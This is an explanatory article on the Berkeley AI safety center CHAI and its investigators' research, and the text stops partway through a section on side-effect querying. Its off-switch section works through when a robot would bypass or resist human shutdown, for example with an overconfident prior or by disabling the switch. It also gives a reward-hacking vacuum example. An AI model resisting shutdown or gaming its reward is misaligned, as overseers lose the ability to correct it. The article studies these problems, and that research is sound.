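# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's faculty network: its co-principal investigators and their research at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton

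## Who are the center's investigators, and what is their role?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. It aims to turn AI research toward systems that people can keep under control, even once those systems make decisions as well as people do or better. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched it in 2016. Four of the professors who joined him at the outset worked at other universities, two at Cornell University and two at the University of Michigan. Psychologists Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo belonged to the center while at Berkeley and later moved to Princeton University.

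The principal investigator on a research grant is responsible for the work, and a co-principal investigator (co-PI) shares that responsibility. CHAI's investigators study robots, markets, logic and human reasoning, but they share a view about what a machine should aim at.

### A machine that has to find out what people want

Most AI research tries to build an agent that maximizes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. The designer writes the rule, and everybody assumes it is right. Russell calls this the standard model. His textbook gives a simple example of how it fails, in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

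In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) describes CHAI's alternative, in which the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what that future is, and people's behavior is evidence about it.

Part of this came from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behavior of someone pursuing it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using it directly. First, a robot that watches its owner in the morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing her some. Designers can easily fix this by making the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, the robot's objective. The second problem is more fundamental because the technique assumes that the person is an expert who acts as though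 the robot weren't there, and someone making coffee efficiently isn't teaching anyone how to make it.

Their answer was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a two-player game that CHAI now also calls an assistance game. The players, a human and a robot, receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and revises that distribution as it watches her. The human teaches and the robot learns because doing so raises their shared payoff, without any rule requiring it.

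In one example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as an expert's choice would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less but leads the robot to make 50 of each. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot also did better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after expert ones.

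Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* brought the idea to the public, but the mathematics is joint work. Russell wrote the CIRL paper with Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, two of CHAI's Berkeley investigators, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student whom the other three advised. Abbeel had developed algorithms that let helicopters learn from demonstrations to fly aerobatics only exceptional pilots can manage. Dragan runs a laboratory on human-robot interaction. The paper draws on both specialties and treats learning from demonstrations as a special case of the game.

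The original method computes the best pair of strategies as if someone could program the human as well as the robot, a practical weakness its developers conceded. It was also slow. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their version also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational.

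### The off switch, worked through

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four authors, applies the idea to whether a capable machine would let people turn it off, a question that had mostly been argued informally. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch.

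Suppose that, on the robot's information, the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing the action and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4, entirely because in the bad cases the human presses the switch and prevents a loss of 10. The paper proves that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to it being bad.

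This all depends on the human knowing what the action is worth to her and choosing accordingly. Suppose she chooses correctly only with probability p, whether the action is good or bad for her. Waiting is then worth 10p − 4, which beats acting only if p is above 0.6. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, as in this example, a robot that leans toward acting should wait only if the human's probability of choosing correctly is higher than the probability the robot assigns to the action being good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

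For convenience, they modeled human mistakes as growing rarer as the stakes rise, and they assumed a bell-shaped distribution for the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop outside CHAI, argues that these assumptions are usually unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five summary statistics determine that choice.

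The robot's prior, meaning its starting beliefs, can also undo the result. If the robot starts with a prior of 0.99 that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so waiting is no longer worthwhile if the human errs more than once in a hundred times. The calculation is the same whether or not the 0.99 is well founded. Russell acknowledges this about CHAI's own work, writing that a system with a wrong prior, which comes to believe mistakenly that it knows human preferences perfectly, "can still resist shutdown". Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. The game also leaves out other sources of information. A robot that could learn about the objective elsewhere might disable the switch and do so before deciding.

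So the result is partial, and CHAI presents it that way. It replaces a vague worry with a condition people can check by comparing how sure the machine is with how reliable its overseer is.

### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization with a program on risks from advanced AI, supported the center's launch in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years. Its announcement lists seven people besides Russell. Lombrozo was not one of them, and Griffiths was still at Berkeley.

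| Investigator | Post in the 2016 announcement | Post on CHAI's 2026 faculty list |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley, computer science (leader) | Berkeley |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley, computer science | Berkeley |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley, computer science | Berkeley |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley, psychology and cognitive science | Princeton |
| Bart Selman | Cornell, computer science | Cornell |
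| Joseph Halpern | Cornell, computer science | absent |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan, computer science | Michigan |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan, computer science | Michigan |
| Tania Lombrozo | absent | Berkeley (out of date: she is at Princeton) |
| Emma Pierson | absent | Berkeley |
| Serina Chang | absent | Berkeley |

The announcement lists the seven together under the heading "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators", so it is unclear whether all of them were co-PIs in the strict sense. CHAI later treated them as one group of faculty investigators.

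The proposed research had four parts. One was learning values from several kinds of source at once, such as text and video. Another was handling objectives that contain half-defined terms like "health" and "death". The center might also study the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited computing ability, and conceptual questions such as trade-offs among people and whether values stay stable in the long term. The part on the structure of human values suits Griffiths, whose field is mathematical models of thinking. None of the four parts is explicitly about markets, for which Wellman was known, or automated reasoning, for which Selman was known.

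Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the center were mostly about building a field. It thought a center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, let people already in the field spend more time on it, and help establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. It also wanted to support Russell, whom it considered more focused on the risks from AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. These reasons do not depend on what Halpern or Singh would work on, but they help explain why it was worth including well-known professors from two other universities.

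The funder forecast a 50% chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good. The spending target was fairly ambitious, since the grant comes to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. He had other money, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but the funder understood that most of it was already committed.

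### Later grants and a shifting list

Open Philanthropy later made two more grants to CHAI. In 2019 it gave $200,000 over two years, which CHAI planned to spend on research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support for five years, to 2026, to expand research and student training. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the renewal in April 2024 and now lists it as $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year, more than double the annual rate of the founding grant.

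All three grants went to UC Berkeley. The founding announcement gives no breakdown of the money among Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, so being named in it is not evidence that CHAI funded a professor's research.

By September 2020, Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff. Russell, the seven from the grant and Lombrozo add up to nine, and the same document calls Lombrozo and Griffiths "CHAI PIs" at Princeton. Later counts are unreliable. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeats the figures of nine investigators and 18 affiliates, although a later page of the report announces eight new affiliates.

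The 2026 faculty list on CHAI's *Our People* page has ten names. It adds Pierson and Chang, both assistant professors at Berkeley who apply data science to subjects such as health and inequality, and no longer includes Halpern, who died in February 2026. Some of the biographies are years old. In hers, Lombrozo is still due to join Princeton "in July 2018", and Pierson invites students to apply in the fall of 2024. Being listed means that CHAI counts a person among its faculty, but not necessarily that the person currently works with CHAI.

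### What the title involved

The investigators' most visible work for CHAI was training students. Besides Hadfield-Menell, who later became a professor at MIT, CHAI lists Lawrence Chan as a student of Dragan and Russell, Thanard Kurutach as a student of Abbeel and Russell, and Vael Gates as a student of Griffiths. Jaime Fisac, now a professor at Princeton, worked under both Dragan and Griffiths on a version of CIRL in which the human teaches deliberately and the robot takes this into account. The resulting paper is one of several that Dragan and Griffiths wrote together.

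Besides supervision, Russell describes two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and a series of graduate courses that began when he and Dragan taught "Human-Compatible AI" in the spring of 2016. There was also an annual invitation-only workshop, which grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported that the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. That is a high share, but earlier participants had recommended the guests.

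Most of this took place in one building. A professor at Cornell or Michigan could come to the workshop and write papers with colleagues at Berkeley, but could not easily attend a weekly seminar there, at least before the pandemic moved such meetings online. For investigators at other universities, the title probably meant running their own group that CHAI counted as a branch.

Affiliates are more loosely connected to CHAI, which lists them separately from its faculty investigators. They need not be professors. The eight whom Russell announced in 2022 include the philosopher Niko Kolodny, the Oxford engineer Jakob Foerster and the author Brian Christian. Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist from Brussels, became an affiliate after a research visit. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, adds four more and lists affiliates' papers under a separate heading. In practice the roles overlap, since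 affiliates also advise CHAI's students, but affiliates have their main commitments elsewhere.

### Professors with other jobs

Abbeel now has a major role at Amazon. He co-founded the robotics company Covariant and moved from there to Amazon in August 2024, according to The Robot Report. When Amazon opened a San Francisco laboratory for AI agents, it gave his title as "Amazon Scholar, Robotics". In December 2025 it announced that he would lead its frontier model research team, which builds the company's base model. His CHAI biography mentions none of this. It describes him as a Berkeley professor, and the latest industry job it lists is a research post at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

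Abbeel held that earlier post at OpenAI while he was working on the off-switch paper, which lists both OpenAI and Berkeley under his name, so a job in industry did not keep him from CHAI's central work then. He now runs the team behind a large company's main model, which is a heavier commitment and puts him in charge of building the kind of system that CHAI exists to make safe. His Berkeley title alone is weak evidence that he still has much time for the center.

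CHAI's page lists Dragan only as an associate professor at Berkeley, and Singh only as a professor and director of the AI laboratory at Michigan. Singh works there on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward by trial and error. Because other entries on the page are old, we can't tell from these biographies whether either researcher also works in industry. The page lists the remaining investigators only as professors at the universities in the table.

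### Which papers belong to CHAI

CHAI's investigators have several employers and funders, so the center should not be credited with everything they publish. A paper can be tied to CHAI if its authors acknowledge the center's funding or if CHAI lists it among its publications. Otherwise, it is work that an investigator did in another capacity, even if its subject is close to CHAI's own research.

An acknowledgment of CHAI in a paper is stronger evidence of a connection to the center than a listing by CHAI. In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank CHAI, the US defense research agency DARPA, the Future of Life Institute and others for support. The off-switch paper has a similar acknowledgment, and CHAI lists both papers.

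A listing alone is weaker evidence that CHAI funded a paper, because CHAI evidently listed its investigators' work whether or not it had paid for it. The publication appendix to CHAI's 2020 report includes an article by Wellman and two co-authors on bidding strategies in auctions, which it dates to 2012, four years before CHAI existed.

The main account of achievements in the 2020 report, headed "Specific outputs", has fourteen items, from *Human Compatible* and CIRL to attacks on game-playing systems. It leaves out work from "the two CHAI satellite groups at Michigan and Cornell", according to a note at the top. The report's appendix does include their papers. Halpern is an author of 27 entries, Wellman of 11, Singh of 5 and Selman of 1.

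## What did Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman contribute at Cornell?

Most of the Cornell papers that CHAI counts as its own are Halpern's. Many of them deal with who or what caused a bad outcome and how much blame they deserve. Lawyers and philosophers asked these questions long before computer scientists did, but Halpern wanted answers precise enough for a machine to compute. Selman worked on automated planning, in which a program has to find a long sequence of moves that reaches a goal.

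### What counts as a cause

The obvious test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a standard example of how this test fails. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his own rock and shattered it. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter, though it plainly did.

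Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl handled such cases with structural causal models. A model consists of variables and equations, and each equation fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. Factors outside the model set the starting values. The bottle story needs three variables, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- ST: Suzy throws (set from outside, here 1)
- BT: Billy throws, with the equation BT = 1 − ST
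- BS: the bottle shatters, with BS = 1 if either ST or BT is 1

Setting ST to 0 and working through the other equations shows what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown. Billy would have thrown, and the bottle would still have shattered.

The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause has three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, it must be possible to prevent the outcome by changing the cause while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Without the third condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

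The second condition resolves the bottle case. Billy did not in fact throw, so we may hold BT at 0. If we also change ST to 0, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

The definition went through several versions. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern recounts that the first version allowed too many hypothetical situations, and that the revised version still gave answers most people would reject. He concluded that equations alone could not capture causation and added a theory of defaults, meaning assumptions about what normally happens. The version above, which is stricter than the earlier ones, comes from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). He wrote there that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the "right" one, and that he could hope at most to show that his was useful.

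Halpern and Pearl published the first version of their definition of actual causality in 2001, well before CHAI existed. Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, which CHAI lists among its publications, came out in the year the center opened. CHAI can take credit only for some of the work he built on the definition.

### How much blame

A person can cause a bad outcome without deserving blame for it. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist then at MIT, measured blame on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree of blame depends on how much the agent could have lowered the chance of the outcome, and on what the agent would have had to sacrifice to do so. The sacrifice matters when, for example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob, even though his choice determined whether Tom died.

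For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome, their formula is:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is under a than under a′, or zero if it is not more likely. The extra cost is zero if a′ is the cheaper action. N can be any number larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest value across all alternatives.

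Suppose a car makes a maneuver that has no cost and a 0.3 chance of causing a crash. Another maneuver would have had a 0.1 chance and a cost of 20, with N set to 100. The car's blame relative to that alternative is (0.3 − 0.1) × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the car could also have removed the risk entirely at a cost of 60, that option would give 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The overall blame would still be 0.16, because it is the larger of the two values.

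In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, causation depends on what happened, but blame depends on what an agent could have expected beforehand, so whether the car crashed doesn't affect the calculation of blame. The calculation can also use probabilities other than the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may sincerely believe it is safe, but we would judge her by what she ought to have believed.

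The formula can assign zero blame to someone who kills on purpose, which many people will find hard to accept. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, not knowing that Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if the poisoning didn't happen. Jones caused the death and intended it, but if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did, so δ and Jones's blame are both zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this because, they argue, nobody can really be certain of such a thing, and any doubt about Black's success makes Jones's blame positive. They also keep causation, blame and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility, without a rule for combining them, so zero blame doesn't completely clear Jones.

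Their test for intention is roughly whether the agent would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person, would have diverted it even if that person had survived, so they did not intend the death.

They cite experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and others as evidence that people reason somewhat like this. More participants judged it permissible to divert the trolley when doing so saved more people, or when the person saved was the agent's brother. This supports the general idea that people weigh benefits when they make moral judgments, but it does not test the formula for blame.

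### Sharing blame in a group

The formula fails when many people act at once. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. No fisherman could have changed much alone, so under the formula each one's blame is close to zero, although together they are clearly at fault.

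They solve this by first working out how much blame the group deserves. They ask how far the fishermen could have lowered the risk by coordinating, for example by setting up a system of fines, and how much effort that would have taken. The group deserves a lot of blame if coordinating would have been easy, and little if it was nearly impossible, as it would be if no two fishermen spoke the same language.

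They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. A member's share is the amount by which they raise the group's blame when they join it, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. This is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the members doesn't change their shares, and a member who adds more to every possible group doesn't get a smaller share. If the 100 fishermen are identical and the group's blame is 1, each gets 0.01.

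Friedenberg and Halpern also work through an example in which a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill everyone thinks is good. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. In the basic case, a member who voted no thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that each colleague who joined in applying social pressure would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points, at a cost of 100 each, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. The table shows how the results change with her beliefs, her costs and her vote.

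| Change from the basic case | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds three points per colleague, not five | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Most of these changes are unsurprising. The less she stood to lose by voting yes, the more she is to blame for voting no. More surprisingly, the third row shows that weaker social pressure lowers the group's blame but slightly raises hers, because her own vote matters more when the group can do less. Even the member who voted yes gets a little blame, since she could have pressed her colleagues to vote yes too.

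Each row is based on one member's beliefs, so figures for members with different beliefs will not add up to a single total for the committee. A court would have to decide whose beliefs to use. The philosopher David Cooper raised an older objection to dividing blame at all. He compared a group's responsibility to the flavor of a stew, which comes from the whole mixture and can't be split among the ingredients. Friedenberg and Halpern recognize that someone who agrees with Cooper would reject the condition that individual shares must add up to the group's total.

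### When an action harms someone

Halpern's work on harm had a more immediate legal purpose. The European Union's proposed AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, but philosophers had failed to agree on a definition, and some had suggested giving up on the concept.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility, which represents what the person affected could reasonably expect. Under their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome's utility for them is below the default and taking that action, rather than an alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

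The default lets them distinguish harming a person from failing to help. If Batman thinks about giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he is not harmed because he had no reason to expect the clubs. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, the default is different, and Batman does harm him by keeping the clubs. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

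Their main example is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a highway. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will crash in eight. It steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have. No injury has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default is no injury.

If the car's only options were to swerve into the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob. As with Suzy and Billy, if we hold fixed the fact that no collision took place and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt. But doing nothing would actually have led to the collision, which is worse. The paper therefore adds a stricter notion, under which an action is not a strict harm if the alternative would have turned out worse. By that standard, the manufacturer can defend the car. Bob replies that the car could also have alerted him, and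 that he would then have steered around the obstacle. If he would have done so, the car strictly harmed him.

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson object that this definition is too permissive because it lets the analyst choose any hypothetical situation that produces a harm. They argue that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not enough. The car example supports them, since it seems odd to say that a car harmed its passenger by choosing the milder of the only two crashes available. They object much less to strict harm, which they consider nearly the same as their own definition.

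Their own approach compares an action with a default action instead of a default utility, and Beckers and colleagues found a problem with that too. A doctor might follow the clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did not depart from it, so under this definition the doctor did no harm, though the patient would disagree. A default utility avoids this problem because it depends on how the patient could expect to fare, not on what the doctor was supposed to do.

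In a sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers extended the definition to say how much harm an action does.

### Who chooses the numbers?

All these definitions need inputs that the mathematics does not supply. In the earlier car example, the blame was 0.16 with N at 100. With the same car and road, it falls to 0.04 if N is 25 and rises to 0.196 if N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective, and that what counts as a cost depends partly on who builds the model.

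The choice of variables matters just as much. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man there. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him, whereas a single variable for both makes the killing intended too.

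In their paper on harm, Halpern and his co-authors call the freedom to choose a default a feature rather than a flaw, because it shows where people disagree. A family and a hospital may accept the same facts about a tumor that an AI system missed and differ only over what care the patient was entitled to expect. Halpern and his co-authors also argue that people can't debate this properly until they make the causal structure explicit.

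That is a good answer for a court or a regulator, who can argue over the model afterward, but it is less satisfactory for a machine that has to act, because somebody must choose N and the default in advance. That person is in the same position as the designer in Russell's standard model, who writes down an objective and hopes it is right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw part of the difficulty. They noted that real agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and suggested studying what happens with a set of probability measures instead of a single one. In an assistance game, the machine starts out uncertain about what people value and tries to learn it. Such a game could supply the values that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach needs.

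Beckers and colleagues also argued that machines need a formal definition of harm because, unlike people, they have no informal understanding of it. Language models have weakened that argument, since they can apply the everyday word "harm" to unfamiliar cases fairly well, but the legal argument still holds.

### Simple models of complicated systems

Halpern's work with the philosopher Sander Beckers on causal abstraction is less about morals and may have more practical use. The two studied when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. For example, a detailed model of an election has a variable for every voter, while a simple one has only each party's share of the vote and the winner. The simple model is a good abstraction if changing the shares in it gives the same winner as changing individual votes in the detailed model to produce those shares.

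Beckers and Halpern set out the theory of causal abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended it to simple models that are only roughly right, which include most useful ones.

This helps researchers understand what a neural network is doing. A trained network is a causal model with a huge number of variables, and researchers can intervene on it by overwriting the activity of particular units. If they suspect that the network solves a task by a simple procedure, they can write that procedure as a small causal model, make matching changes to both models, and see whether the results agree.

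*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey of this approach, credits Beckers and his co-authors with formally introducing causal abstraction in a series of increasingly strict definitions. It adds that a 2017 paper by other researchers had laid much of the mathematical groundwork. Halpern was therefore one of several people who developed the idea, and others applied it to neural networks.

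### How much of this was CHAI's work?

The 2018 paper on blame, the 2019 paper on groups and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* all thank Open Philanthropy for a grant. None of them names CHAI or identifies the grant, but it was probably CHAI's founding grant, since Open Philanthropy had listed Halpern in its announcement of that grant. All three also thank the US National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office.

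CHAI lists the paper on groups, both abstraction papers and *Quantifying Harm* among its publications. The first paper on harm does not appear beside its sequel, so its connection to the center is less clear. CHAI did regard the subject as its own, since its publications page lists "the foundations of rational agency and causality" first among the areas it has concentrated on most.

Halpern kept working on the definition of causation until near the end of his life. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) separated the definition's main ideas from structural equations, so that it can apply to any model that represents what would have happened in other circumstances. The new version also covers causes and effects that involve beliefs, which matters for explaining why people act as they do.

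Halpern died of cancer on February 13, 2026, at 72. Most of his career was unrelated to CHAI. Finger Lakes Daily News' *Joseph Y. Halpern* (2026) records that he spent nearly 30 years at Cornell, wrote more than 300 papers and won the Gödel and Dijkstra prizes, two of the main awards in theoretical computer science.

### Selman's puzzles

Selman's best-known work for the center is about Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible many moves later. This makes Sokoban hard for reinforcement learning, because a program that tries moves more or less at random almost never solves a difficult puzzle, and so almost never gets a reward to learn from.

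*A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), which Selman co-wrote, gets around this by having the program practice on easier puzzles first. It needs no examples of solved puzzles, and works in a loop:

1. The system creates a pool of smaller puzzles from the hard one.
2. A selection rule picks a batch for the learning program to attempt. The rule is a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for dividing attempts among options whose payoffs are unknown.
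3. The learning program tries the batch and trains its neural network on the results.
4. The results also change how likely the rule is to pick each puzzle next time.

Selman and his co-authors improved the system further by rewarding the program for curiosity and using a neural network designed for graphs.

Other CHAI members were interested in the same technique. Russell reported in 2022 that a *Science* article about AI systems that design their own lessons had featured three papers by CHAI members: Selman's, one by a group including Abbeel, and one by a group including Russell.

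The Sokoban work has little direct bearing on safety. The puzzle's goal is fixed and fully known, a setup CHAI was founded to move beyond, and the result is a program that plans better. The argument that safety researchers need to understand how capable planners learn would justify almost any research in AI.

The way CHAI categorizes Selman's work suggests a similar view. Its publications page lists at least seven other papers by him. Four of them, including two on Sokoban or related planning methods, are under "AI capabilities, uncategorized", and the other three are under multi-agent research. One of those three is about fairness among cooperating agents, which is closer to the center's concerns. Another has "alignment" in its title, but the word there means agreement between two parts of a learning system, not between a machine and the people it serves.

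## What did Satinder Singh and Michael Wellman contribute at Michigan?

Singh's work for the center is closer to its main question than Selman's. Singh and his colleagues studied how a machine can learn what people want, first by watching them do a series of tasks and later by asking them questions. Wellman studies how many agents with different interests interact, usually in a financial market.

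### Why one task is not enough

A basic weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many different reward functions explain the same behavior. Suppose a household robot watches its owner carry coffee to her study, walking around a pale rug instead of across it. She may dread stains, mildly dislike them, or just prefer to pass the window. Even a reward function that gives zero to everything fits, because it makes every route equally good. The robot can copy her route tomorrow, but it can't tell from what it saw whether it should cross the rug to reach a burning pan.

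In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh had the robot learn from the same person across many tasks. They split the person's reward function into two parts, Y = θ + R. The robot is given R, the reward for the task at hand, such as delivering coffee quickly. It has to learn θ, which covers what the person cares about in every task, such as her health, her money and staying within the law. One of their examples is a car that parks successfully but boxes in neighboring cars, because R rewards parking and leaves out courtesy.

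If the robot can choose the tasks, it learns quickly. Suppose the owner's penalty for a dirty rug is between 0 and 1. The robot sets up a task in which crossing the rug saves time worth 0.5, and she walks around it, so the penalty is at least 0.5. In the next task, crossing saves time worth 0.75 and she crosses, so the penalty is at most 0.75. Each task halves the range, and after ten tasks it is narrower than 0.001. The robot can do this for all her concerns at once if the tasks are suitably designed. The only thing it can never learn is whether she adds the same constant to the reward of every situation, which doesn't affect what she does.

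Few people would let a robot plan their day as a series of experiments, so in the more realistic version tasks arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The robot keeps track of the reward functions it has not ruled out and acts as though the one in the middle were right. If its plan is worth less to the owner than the best plan by more than a tolerance ε, she shows it what she would have done. Otherwise, the robot changes nothing.

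When she corrects the robot, her plan is better than the robot's under her real reward function, but the robot's plan looked at least as good under its current guess, the reward function in the middle of those still possible. The real one must therefore lie on a known side of a cut through the middle, so the robot discards the other half. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around what is left and takes its center as the new guess.

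With a single concern, the ellipsoid is a range of numbers. Suppose dirtying the rug really makes her 0.8 worse off, the robot's range is 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. The robot guesses 0.5 and crosses the rug to save 0.6. This leaves her 0.2 worse off overall, so she corrects it, and the robot narrows its range to between 0.5 and 1 and guesses 0.75. Later it crosses to save 0.77. That is still the wrong choice, but she lets it go because it leaves her only 0.03 worse off, which is less than ε.

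Amin and colleagues proved that a robot learning d concerns in this way makes at most 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. With ε at 0.1, that is about 100 mistakes for three concerns and about 1,060 for ten. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot would probably do better. But Amin and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d.

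The bound counts a dirty rug and a burned-down kitchen as one mistake each. It also assumes that the owner notices every serious mistake and demonstrates the best behavior perfectly. Amin and colleagues say that a bad plan the owner doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake, but that reasoning is weak when the harm shows up later.

They point out that CIRL covers only a single task, so the ambiguity about rewards remains. They suggest that combining the two approaches would be an interesting next step.

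CHAI lists the paper, but the acknowledgments name only the National Science Foundation and a Michigan fellowship. Amin and Singh had posted an earlier version in January 2016, months before the center opened. CHAI therefore has a weak claim to the result, although few papers from outside Berkeley fit the center's research program better.

### Asking before acting

Singh, his Michigan colleague Edmund Durfee and Shun Zhang worked out how a robot could ask its user questions instead of learning from corrections, which requires it to make mistakes first. Their 2018 paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describes a robot with a definite goal, such as turning off a switch across the office. Its user has mentioned only some of the things it may change on the way.

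The robot treats everything else as off-limits until the user gives permission. This is safe, but it may leave the robot with only a very slow route. Asking about every object in the building would be too tedious for the user, so the robot may ask only one question, about a limited number of items.

It first drops the items that can't affect the robot's best route. In the paper's example, the quickest route dirties a carpet, and the next best ones open a door and in some cases move a box. The example also has a second box and a second door, which the robot's best route would never touch whatever the user permitted, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

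The robot then chooses among the remaining items by minimax regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question. The robot works out the largest possible regret for each question and picks the question for which this is smallest.

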